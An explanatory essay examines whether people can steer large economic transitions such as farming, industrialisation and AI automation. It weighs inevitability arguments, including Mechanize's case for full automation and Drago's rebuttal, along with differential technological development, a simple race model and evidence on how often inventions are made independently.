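# Can people steer large economic transitions, or are they carried along by them?

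## What would count as steering an economic transition?

An economic transition is a lasting change in how most of an economy produces. The two standard cases are the adoption of farming and industrialisation. Beginning roughly 12,000 years ago, people in several parts of the world went from living mainly by hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping animals. From the late eighteenth century, first in Britain and then elsewhere, producers moved from hand work and muscle power to machines powered by coal and steam.

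Farming and industrialisation affected living standards very differently. Economists call the world before industrialisation Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, because better techniques produced more food, which led to more people, and the extra people pushed income per head back to about where it started. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes a world in which more productive land had denser populations, not richer ones, and income per head did not tend to rise with technical progress. Industrialisation broke that pattern, whereas farming had not and may have made people worse off. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that the health and welfare of the median human probably fell over the long period between the agricultural and industrial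 revolutions. If so, most people lived through a transition that few of them would have chosen.

Did people in past economic transitions have alternatives to choose from? The question also matters now, because automation by artificial intelligence may turn out to be a third such transition. The inevitability thesis holds that constraints and incentives fix the main course of these transitions, and that human choice can at most delay them. Its opponents point to laws, states, workers and inventors that changed what happened. Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions, so it helps to separate the questions first.

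### Five things people might change

People might affect whether a transition happens, when it happens, in what order its technologies arrive, what form it takes, and who gains from it.

"Whether" is the most dramatic of these and the hardest to test, because the test requires a comparison with a world in which the transition did not happen. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr imagines the world without the Industrial Revolution in the West. Trade, better government and capital accumulation still produce growth there, but it is feeble by modern standards and is not sustained, because wars or population pressure keep undoing it.

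Delaying a technology can change what happens afterwards, although it may change only the date. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) illustrates this with a formal model in which society does not know at the start whether a new technology is good or bad, and a slow scale-up leaves time to find out. The model also allows for a second benefit. Suppose a bad technology can become good, because somebody writes the rules or develops the vaccine that tames it, at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the scale at which people already use the technology and *t* is time. If λ falls as *l* grows, meaning that harms are harder to fix once the technology is widespread, then a slow scale-up also makes them more likely to be fixed, and control over the date indirectly gives control over who gets hurt.

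The form of a transition depends on design. Dafoe's example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. A city can be just as industrial with wide streets or narrow ones. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, draws on the historian David Noble to argue that the interplay of interests shapes both the choice of technology and who benefits or is harmed by it.

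Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can consistently believe that industrialisation would have happened whatever people did and that its gains could have been distributed in many different ways.

### Changing the order

Steering the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technological development. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in a 2002 paper. The physicist Michael Nielsen reprints and examines that paper in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), and shows that Bostrom started from something close to the inevitability thesis. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some weapons a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he said people can affect the rate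 of development and potentially the sequence. The strategy is therefore for people who have largely given up on controlling whether a technology is developed.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) names three kinds of technology worth advancing, and Dafoe, a co-author, gave an example of each on the podcast. The seatbelt is a safety technology that could in principle have been ready when cars arrived, because it didn't depend on cars existing first. A vaccine developed before a disease spreads is a defence. Wind and solar power are substitutes for fossil fuels, and might have displaced them earlier if someone had brought their costs down sooner.

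To steer a transition, someone has to foresee what a technology will do and have some means of changing when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Dafoe sounded less hopeful in the interview. Someone has to see two viable paths at a time when intervening would matter and nobody else is already doing it, then predict where each path leads. Knowing even one viable next step is worth a lot of money, and people in the market are already looking for it. The seatbelt illustrates another part of the difficulty, since almost nobody would have paid for one before there were cars.

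It can also be hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought the nuclear missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make a first strike by the United States more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen thinks the distinction is often clear for current technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but becomes less clear over the long run, which is where it was supposed to help.

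The order in which technologies arrive is also a concern with AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI systems take over AI research, offensive capabilities might arrive before the defences against them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether speeding up defences can be enough, because they would have to work in every relevant domain, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. This is a good objection to relying on defence alone, but it does not show that nobody can influence the order, and the paper acknowledges that speeding up defences may avert some risks.

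### Three conditions

For all five questions, someone steered a transition if they had a real alternative, taking it would have changed the outcome, and the change was roughly what they intended.

Many famous cases fail one of these conditions. Henry Ford had an alternative, since he could have done something else with his life. But Mokyr reports the argument, common among economic historians, that somebody else would then have produced the cheap mass-market car. If that is right, Ford fails the second condition, at least on whether such cars would exist. Gavrilo Princip, who shot the heir to the Austrian throne in 1914, could have held his fire. If the First World War was as accidental as some historians think, that would have changed the economic history of a continent that went through decades of inflation, unemployment and fiscal chaos. Princip still didn't steer the European economy,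 because he intended none of this.

Nielsen offers a plausible example of steering in the opposition to nuclear power. Opponents did not stop nuclear power overall, but they may have stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential, largely by making development too expensive rather than by winning a ban. This would count as steering because they could have chosen not to act, some reactors went undeveloped, and they intended that result. Steering can also turn out badly, and Nielsen leaves open whether the result was good for humanity.

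The conditions for steering can be met to different degrees. For example, an option that would bankrupt the firm choosing it is barely an alternative. Much of the argument for inevitability is that most of the apparent options in history were like this.

### Contingency without control

An outcome is contingent if it could easily have been different. It can be contingent without being under anyone's control, but people who have shown that an outcome was contingent often write as if they had shown that someone controlled it.

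The Black Death shows the difference between a large economic change and a steered one. In October 1347 ships from the Crimean port of Kaffa brought plague to Messina in Sicily, and within about five years it had killed between 30% and 50% of the population across Europe and the Middle East. Because it killed people but left land, buildings and tools untouched, labour became scarce and wages rose. According to Jedwab and colleagues, serfdom later declined in western Europe, religious institutions lost authority and states grew stronger. These changes altered who gained far more than most reforms do, but they fail the first condition for steering because nobody chose them over an alternative.

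Chance also strongly affected where the plague struck. Messina was only the 55th largest city in Europe in 1300. Trento lost about 80% of its people and nearby Verona about 45%, while Milan came through comparatively unscathed. From Kaffa the disease might as easily have travelled up the Danube to Vienna, or along a trade route through Prague and Leipzig. With so many possible routes, plague would quite possibly have reached Europe by one of them. How accidental an event looks therefore depends on how specifically it is described, and here the route and the local death tolls look much more accidental than the arrival.

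Mokyr writes that, for an economist, contingency depends on how many paths an economy can settle on and how stable they are. If there is a single stable path, the economy returns to it after every accident. If there are several, a small shock may decide which one it ends up on. And if the economy is on an unstable path, a small shock can move it off that path permanently.

Suppose income per head in an economy rests at 100. A plague kills a third of the workers, and the survivors, with more land each, earn 140. If 100 is the only resting point, higher incomes allow more children to survive, the population grows back, land per worker shrinks, and after some generations income returns to 100. But suppose there is a second resting point at 150, and income drifts toward it from anywhere above 130 and back to 100 from anywhere below. Then the same plague moves the economy permanently to 150, while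 a milder one that raised income only to 120 would be followed by a return to 100.

Something like both versions may have happened in Europe after the plague. In some regions, according to a working paper by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, rising births and falling deaths eventually cancelled the gain in income. They credit the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth with the argument that elsewhere, richer survivors bought more urban goods, so cities grew. Because city dwellers died younger, population stayed in check and incomes remained permanently higher. The evidence for the simple Malthusian story is mixed, so this example is more an illustration than a proof.

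Under Mokyr's definition, the inevitability thesis becomes the claim that there is one stable path and that any departure from it is temporary. An economy on a single path can still be delayed, which matters to the people who live through the delay, but its destination can change for good only if there is a second stable path. Mokyr thinks that more than one is likely, and he cites the First World War as an accident that threw Europe's economies off course. But he also says that they resumed their paths after three decades (longer in the east), which is what the single-path view would predict. Dafoe mentions that Germany and Japan recovered faster from the Second World War, returning to their pre-war trajectories within a decade of their devastation.

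### What determinism does and does not claim

The claim at issue here is determinism about history, the idea that constraints and incentives fix the broad course of events by working through the choices people make. It differs from physical determinism, the view that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. It also differs from fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does.

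Physical determinism is not at issue here. A parliament's vote may have causes stretching back to the Big Bang, but it can still be true that the factories would have been different had the vote gone the other way, which is all the second condition requires. Historical determinism also doesn't depend on physical determinism. The broad course of history could be fixed even if individual events were unpredictable, just as a casino makes money even though each spin of the roulette wheel is unpredictable. Fatalism, the view that the outcome would be the same whatever people did, is easier to refute, and hardly anyone defends it. Farming would have ended if every farmer had stopped, so the serious claim is that farmers were never going to stop.

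In an 1894 letter that Mokyr quotes, Friedrich Engels gave one reason why people might not steer a transition even if enough of them would prefer to. He wrote that people make their own history, but so far without a collective will or plan, and that their aims clash, with economic necessity as the result. This explanation rests on a lack of coordination, so it distinguishes one actor's control from a society's. A single mill owner who refuses machines may lose the mill to another owner and change nothing else. But if a law binds all of a country's mill owners equally, they may have an alternative that none of them has alone. Bostrom makes the same point in passing when he writes that how far we can affect the rate and order in which technologies develop depends on how we define "we".

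### Why close and distant views disagree

Dafoe has also tried to explain why scholars of technology divide so sharply over determinism. He points out that the label covers several views. One is technological politics, in which people build their aims into things, as with the boulevards. Another is technological momentum: once Americans had spread their cities out around the car, dense and walkable centres became hard to get back. A third, from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that societies drift on a sea of unintended consequences. The strongest version treats technology as an independent force that carries humans along. By the three conditions, technological politics is a form of steering, while Winner's drift is contingency that nobody steers. A person can accept one and reject the other, so asking whether someone is a technological determinist is a poor question.

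Social constructivists, who criticized the strongest version, studied how particular technologies, such as the bicycle, developed. They found people with competing visions, many dead ends, and no guarantee that the bicycle would end up looking as it does. Technology's Stories agrees with them and also argues that treating technology as an agent hides the interests involved.

Dafoe noticed that researchers' conclusions vary with their methods. Those who study decisions up close tend to find that ideas and individuals mattered, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual seems to have changed, such as the long rise in the speed of transport. Both can be right. For example, the bicycle could have been designed differently, even though transport as a whole kept getting faster.

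His analogy is a science of waves. Some scientists study how wind ripples the water, and others study the waves made by throwing in rocks. A third kind of scientist travels the world and reports that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would never have discovered the tide by studying ripples more closely, and they would be wrong to dismiss the report on the grounds that nobody can yet explain how the Moon pulls on water.

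The analogy is fair, but it slightly overstates how well macro-historical theories can be tested. Tides come in every day on every coast, so a false theory of them would soon fail. The Industrial Revolution happened first in one place, and later industrialisers had earlier ones to copy or to fear, so the cases are few and far from independent. The pattern alone therefore cannot show that people lacked alternatives. Showing that depends heavily on finding a mechanism that explains the pattern as gravity explains tides. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition.

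## What is the argument that no one is in control?

Competition is only one possible mechanism behind the long patterns. In 1847 Karl Marx proposed an older one, the forces of production, meaning the tools, materials and skills a society uses to make things. He wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords, and the steam-mill gives you one with industrial capitalists. Most commentators now reject a purely technological reading of Marx, but Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits his remark about the mills with launching the modern debate.

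### From Marx to Heilbroner

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner found two claims in Marx's remark: that technologies arrive in a fixed sequence, and that each one brings a particular kind of society with it.

Heilbroner thought that technologies do develop in a set order. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what already exists, and scientists can roughly foresee what will be possible in 25 or 50 years. He gave two causes for this order: people can't apply knowledge that nobody has, and they can't build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that does useful work needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner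 called his case plausible rather than proven, partly because it is easy to look at what came first and conclude that it had to come first.

Heilbroner was more cautious about what machines do to society. Steam power required workers to come to one site at fixed hours, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist and used much the same machinery as old-fashioned capitalism, so he suggested that Marx should have written "industrial manager" rather than "industrial capitalist". On this account, technology shapes how people work much more than who owns the factories. Society also affects which technologies take hold. French and then English makers introduced interchangeable parts, which failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them and labour was expensive.

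Heilbroner argued that technology feels like an outside force in a particular period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". In that period, markets reward and spread cheaper techniques, while the agencies that might control technology are still rudimentary. He later moved further towards the view that technology and society shape each other, but he had already made the link to capitalist incentives in 1967. He therefore saw the lack of control as specific to that period, and thought much stronger public control could end it.

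By then, two philosophers had attacked the wider idea that history has a fixed course. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict where history is going because nobody can know in advance what people will discover. His argument is a problem for anyone who claims to know history's course, though history could still have a fixed course that nobody can foresee. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Historical Inevitability* (1954) that praise and blame make no sense if people could never have acted otherwise, and that hardly anyone who talks of inevitable forces is prepared to give them up. He did not claim to have refuted determinism, only to have shown what accepting it would require.

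### Someone, somewhere

Robin Hanson, also an economist, needs no theory of sequence to conclude that nobody is in control. When he gave talks about *The Age of Em*, his book on a future economy in which software copies of human brains do most of the work, audiences kept asking how such a future could happen if most people wouldn't want it. In *No One Rules The World*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he replies that they are treating the future as a weighted average of everyone's wishes. Like Engels, he blames a lack of coordination, and he adds that coordinating takes large organisations, which are often weak, expensive and out of control. He writes that, so far, technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought.

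Hanson's "someone somewhere" claim depends on how many groups could build a technology. Suppose 50 groups could, and each independently has a 98% chance of not building it for a decade. The chance that none of them builds it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so somebody probably will, even though any given group almost certainly won't. With only three capable groups, the chance that nobody builds it rises to 94%. The claim is strongest for cheap technologies that many people can make. It is weaker when few can make them, or when all the groups are subject to one law or depend on one supplier, so that their decisions are no longer independent.

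The rule also depends on the word "enough". Whenever a technology fails to appear, one can say that nobody wanted it enough. Without a separate measure of how much people wanted it, no case could count against the rule.

Since an outcome can be contingent without anyone controlling it, the claim that there is a single destination needs a further argument.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, supply one. They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is the full automation of the economy. In their picture humanity is a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but this only delays the water. They expect roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone now chooses. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

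1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies in a fixed order.
2. Once its prerequisites exist, a technology appears soon afterwards.
3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. Nobody can permanently forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no close substitute.
5. AI that replaces human labour is such a technology.
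6. Therefore people will build it, whatever anyone decides.

The dependence in step 1 is real, but it determines less of the order than it seems to. Lens grinding has to come before telescopes, and generators before electric lighting, but neither pair depends on the other, so the four could arrive in six different orders. Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs is trying to build a different kind of AI, makes the same point in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay, when he argues that nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields. To conclude that technologies arrive in "roughly the same order", Barnett and colleagues would have to show that most of them belong to one long chain of dependence, which they don't try to do.

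Supporting step 2 requires evidence of when an invention became possible that doesn't depend on the invention itself. Besides cases of simultaneous invention, Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power for it existed only from about 2020. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only one case and dates only one ingredient. Drago counters with a primitive Greek computer for tracking the heavens, built in the second century BC. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. One could reply that the Greeks lacked some other prerequisite, such as paying customers. But if the prerequisites include everything that an invention turned out to need, step 2 is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

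As evidence that isolated societies develop in similar ways, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish in 1519. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but he doubts that explanation because a person can push a wheelbarrow. Both sides have chosen cases that suit them. A fair test would start from a list of problems that isolated societies shared and count how often they solved them in the same way. Even perfect convergence would reveal little about timing, since one society might reach the same solution thousands of years after another.

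Both sides give these matters too much space if the question is AI. The conclusion in step 6 depends only on steps 4 and 5, that nobody can forgo overwhelming advantages and that labour-replacing AI offers them. Those claims could both be true even if the Aztecs had never built streets.

Supporting step 4 would take cases in which people tried to do without a technology whose advantages were already plain, including any in which they succeeded. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons and encryption, and explain away nuclear power and human cloning. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated. But Britain was trying to keep the machines to itself, not to forgo them, so its failure shows how hard it is to control who has a technology when one country is already using it. Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored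 printers are a poor test for the same reason, since they wanted to control printing rather than do without it.

Drago calls the position unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, the position's defenders can conclude afterward that it wasn't decisive. The objection is about half right. Barnett and colleagues do offer one test that can be applied in advance, which is whether a substitute works about as well for about the same price, as coal and gas did for nuclear power. But they never say how quick or how overwhelming an advantage must be to count as decisive, and they exempt cloning because its benefits would take many decades to arrive.

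Their substitute test also raises a problem for step 5. The alternative to AI that replaces workers could be AI that makes workers more productive. If that works about as well for about the same price, then by their own reasoning people can forgo full automation. Step 5 therefore requires replacing workers to have a large advantage over assisting them in most jobs. They believe it will, because a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. But that is a forecast about costs, and investment can change costs. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until subsidies and investment had supported it long enough for it to become cheap.

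Barnett and colleagues also concede, almost in passing, that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. This gives up much of their opening claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order and the same way. They still maintain that full automation will happen eventually, but the concession leaves open when it will happen, what rules will govern its use and how the gains will be divided.

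### Should anyone hurry the inevitable?

They nonetheless write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. But few people treat the certainty of death as a reason to die sooner, and the revolution's inevitability is likewise not in itself a reason to hasten it.

Barnett and colleagues supply the missing premise, that earlier is better, by separately claiming that full automation is desirable. They expect vast material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and an unprecedented age of invention. If they are right, these benefits are a good reason to hurry, and they would be just as good a reason if automation were not inevitable. The recommendation therefore depends almost entirely on the benefits, though the essay spends only a few paragraphs on them and is mostly about inevitability.

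Even if automation would bring large benefits, rushing it may reduce them. Suppose it is worth 10 units a year from the day it arrives, and count the total over the next century. If it arrives now, the total is 1,000. If it arrives five years later, the total is 950. But if people use those five years to prepare, and each later year is worth 11 as a result, the total is 1,045 and waiting is better. Waiting breaks even if preparation raises the annual value by about 5%. Advocates of speed and of delay therefore both need to address what people would do with the extra time and whether it would achieve that much.

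Keller raises this objection in *Water Above the Ocean* despite accepting a good deal of technological determinism. Keller thinks the way an economy produces goods largely predicts what its society is like. Rice needs shared irrigation and coordinated draining of the fields, for instance, whereas wheat suits family farms. Keller therefore worries that governments may not treat their citizens well if AI makes their labour unnecessary. The path still matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but the United States became independent quickly, Canada and Australia slowly and peacefully, and India with millions displaced and hundreds of thousands dead.

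Keller answers the stream comparison by pointing out that plenty of the world's water is not at the bottom of the ocean, and some of it has been ice for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live among modern Americans. Keller is not asking for a halt, and wants self-driving cars sooner because delay means more deaths. But Keller argues, much as Berlin did, that people who choose to speed up change should defend that choice and not pose as "innocent agents of gravity".

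Drago's version is harsher. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save and whom to damn, and he thinks the modern equivalent appeals because it leaves nobody to blame. He also argues that anyone who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. That goes too far, because someone can be sure that a railway will reach the town and still work to get it there by spring. Barnett and colleagues say they want to hasten the outcome in this way. But if their work does make it happen sooner, they are responsible for whatever follows from the earlier date.

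Drago also quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence (what it costs to stay alive) at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Such low wages are compatible with the hope of abundance, because people could live on investments or redistributed taxes. Mechanize has argued that they will, pointing to how much governments already redistribute. But Barnett had added that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Whether full automation is desirable therefore depends on who gains, which the inevitability argument doesn't address.

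Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks Mechanize makes this argument to help it recruit, because few people can do the most advanced AI work, and they are easier to hire if they believe that someone else would do it anyway. Drago has an interest too, since Workshop Labs builds AI models meant to serve individual users and needs engineers to believe that such an alternative can win. These interests don't make either side's premises false, but they are good reasons to look hard at Mechanize's claims about the benefits and Drago's claim that assistance can keep up, where the evidence is thin.

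### A dispute about history

Step 5 depends on a forecast that AI will become able to do nearly all work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask why some writers expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across many different tasks) to transform society while others don't, setting aside whether it will help or harm. After comparing both camps' arguments, they conclude that the dispute depends less on technical facts than on differing philosophies of technological history. The camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress speeds up, holds steady or stalls.

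Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast at first and then levelling off, but that successive technologies add up to endless exponential growth. Modis thinks the total is an S-curve too. It is hard to tell who is right from past data alone. An S-curve has the form L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint. Well before the midpoint this is almost exactly Le^(k(t − m)), a plain exponential, so the same early data can support either view. Modis has also made a forecast that was too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, whereas Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92%.

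They argue persuasively that confidence about the far future doesn't come from the data. They also claim that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof, which is truer of some than of others. Whether a machine can really be intelligent may remain a philosophical question, but whether machines can do a given job at a given price can be tested, and price is what matters for an argument about labour.

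### Can belief make it true?

Fisher and Severini also suggest that if general AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Someone who expects a rival to build it has a reason to build it first. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it has a well-known precedent, which appears in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling the metal. The warning led eventually to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb to beat Germany to it, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

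Some people who don't profit from this belief also hold it. The same article describes an October 2025 video in which Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, assumes that AI and robotics will transform the country and argues about who will benefit, proposing a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to see particular technologies as unavoidable and how this affects democracy, since people seldom hold a vote on something they think they can't refuse.

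Belief alone can sometimes decide whether companies race. Suppose two companies are each choosing whether to race or wait. If both wait, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A company that puts the chance of its rival racing at *q* expects 4(1 − *q*) from waiting and 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* from racing, so it races if *q* is above one third. Two companies that trust each other to wait will both wait, and two that don't will both race, so either belief turns out to be correct.

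If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every value of *q*, and convincing both companies that the future is open would make no difference. Something would have to change the payoffs, such as a law with penalties. So the charge that talk of inevitability is self-fulfilling holds only if each competitor would rather wait if the others did, which depends on how much a lone leader stands to win.

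## Would the same technologies have arrived anyway?

Barnett and colleagues claim that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites exist. Much of their evidence is multiple invention, where two or more people independently invent the same thing. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in February 1876 (accounts differ about who reached the patent office first). If Bell had died young, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time. But we can't tell from one case whether inventions are usually like this.

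### Lists and rates

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a catalogue of discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks and found 148 cases between 1420 and 1901. Heleo quotes their remark that further research could extend the list considerably. Brian Potter writes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) that in 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, counted 261. Merton also noticed that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

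Neither catalogue shows what share of inventions had more than one inventor, because nobody counted those that had only one. As the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, such lists show only that multiple invention is possible. The 148 multiples would make most inventions look inevitable if there had been 200 in all, but they could be coincidences if there had been a million. The lists also miss cases. Merton thought that other researchers would have made the single discoveries too, but that they often dropped a project when they heard that someone had beaten them to it. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recorded doing this in 1949.

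The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several catalogues into 1,546 cases and compared how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern typical of rare chance events, and Kelly takes this as a sign that discoverers are more or less interchangeable. They may be, but the same distribution is also consistent with many possible discoveries never being made. If each possible discovery has μ discoverers on average, the share with exactly *k* is μᵏe^(−μ)/*k*!. When μ is 1, about 26% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37% have one, and 37% have none.

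To get a rate, Clancy uses studies that start from a whole population of ideas. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Structural biology allows a better count because researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish. Using this database, Hill and Stein found that two teams had been working on the same protein in 2.9% of cases.

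Kelly thinks scientists' own impressions are by far the best evidence that simultaneous discovery is everywhere, and he cites the same survey, in which more than 60% said that others had anticipated them at least once. But even a small chance of being anticipated on each project adds up over a career. A scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance that somebody else gets there first, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of being anticipated at least once.

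The figures for patents are lower and harder to interpret. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held a contest when two groups claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these contests between 1998 and 2014, about 0.02% of successful applications. To estimate how often inventions were reinvented later, Clancy starts with the 14% of patents that examiners cited within a decade when rejecting a newer application as not novel. Many of the rejected applicants narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. He estimates that at most 57% of these rejections ended the application, which means at most about 8% of patents were later reinvented in that period.

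Clancy hesitates to put much weight on the 8% figure. Some of the rejected applicants may have been adapting a patent they knew about, while other people who would have reinvented something looked it up first and stopped. Inventors have more reason than scientists to stop. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discovery, explains in INSEAD Knowledge that two scientific teams can share credit for a discovery, but the patent system rewards only one.

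### A century or a few months

If an invention had a constant 8% chance per decade of being reinvented, the chance that nobody had reinvented it after *t* years would be 0.92^(*t*/10). The mean wait for a second inventor would then be 10/(−ln 0.92), or about 120 years, and half of all inventions would still have no second inventor after 83 years.

Suppose five teams are pursuing the same invention and the leader drops out. If each of the other four would need two years on average, with a constant and independent chance of finishing, the first of them would finish after about six months on average. Real rivals can be this close. Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe of patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions, in which both sides had a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases and within a year in 70%. Inventors without rivals don't get into such disputes, so the study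 shows how short the delay can be when there is a rival, but not how common rivals are.

Seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. Potter tried to find out how common such cases are among major inventions. He took about 190 inventions from the years 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He accepted three kinds of evidence: a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, a serious attempt to build one, and a success or near-success. He tried to exclude copying, such as the rubber process that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's product. He found that more than one person had worked on 105 of the 190 (55%), and that more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded on 72 (38%). The proportions varied little between decades or between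 kinds of invention. He thinks multiple efforts are common because important problems attract many people, who all draw on the same materials and techniques.

The 55% probably overstates how easily others could have replaced the inventors. It includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. The 38% is better evidence that somebody else was ready. Both counts may miss rivals who gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them, so other people might have been able to make an invention even if it has only one known inventor.

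The low rates and the high ones can both be true because they describe different inventions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patents, 20 might cover inventions that many people are pursuing and that someone would certainly reinvent within ten years, while the other 980 each have a 6% chance of reinvention. The average would be about 8%, even though all 20 of the sought-after inventions would have arrived anyway. Clancy finds signs of such a split. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. He calculates that an idea with a 2–3% chance of discovery each year is more likely than not to go unpublished for 20 years, while at 10% a year the chance of that falls to 12%. Many teams are pursuing AI, so one company's withdrawal would probably not delay it for long.

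Even the long waits affect when an invention arrives more than whether it does. If the chance of reinvention stays constant, however small it is, someone will eventually succeed as long as people keep looking. But the chance may change. If it started at 8% per decade and halved every decade as researchers moved on to other subjects, only about 15% of inventions would ever have a second inventor. The chance may also rise as people learn more about related subjects. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 theory of heredity for 35 years, and then, in Kelly's account, three of them independently rediscovered it within a few years of each other.

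Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and he still found that several people often came up with the same invention independently. But he admits that this is weak evidence until somebody studies these ideas separately from the inventions that people knew they wanted.

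Kelly cites the biographer Walter Isaacson's view that someone else would have found relativity without Einstein, but at least ten years later. Kelly takes this to show that even a genius can bring an inevitable discovery forward only a little. But a ten-year delay can matter a lot. For example, an atomic bomb that was ready in 1955 instead of 1945 could not have been used in the Second World War.

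### The idea and the design

Kelly calls only the general idea of an invention inevitable. The inventor Danny Hillis told him that tens of thousands of people may think of the same possibility, but only one in ten of them imagines how to do it, one in ten of those works out the details, and one in ten of those gets it to work for long. Usually only one person gets the world to adopt it. On this view, someone was bound to succeed with the electric light bulb, which had 23 inventors before Thomas Edison, but the shape of its filament and the design of its base could have been different.

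How people use an idea can matter more than who has it. During the Second World War, six isolated teams of physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked out the formula for the critical mass needed for a chain reaction. Four treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the atomic bomb.

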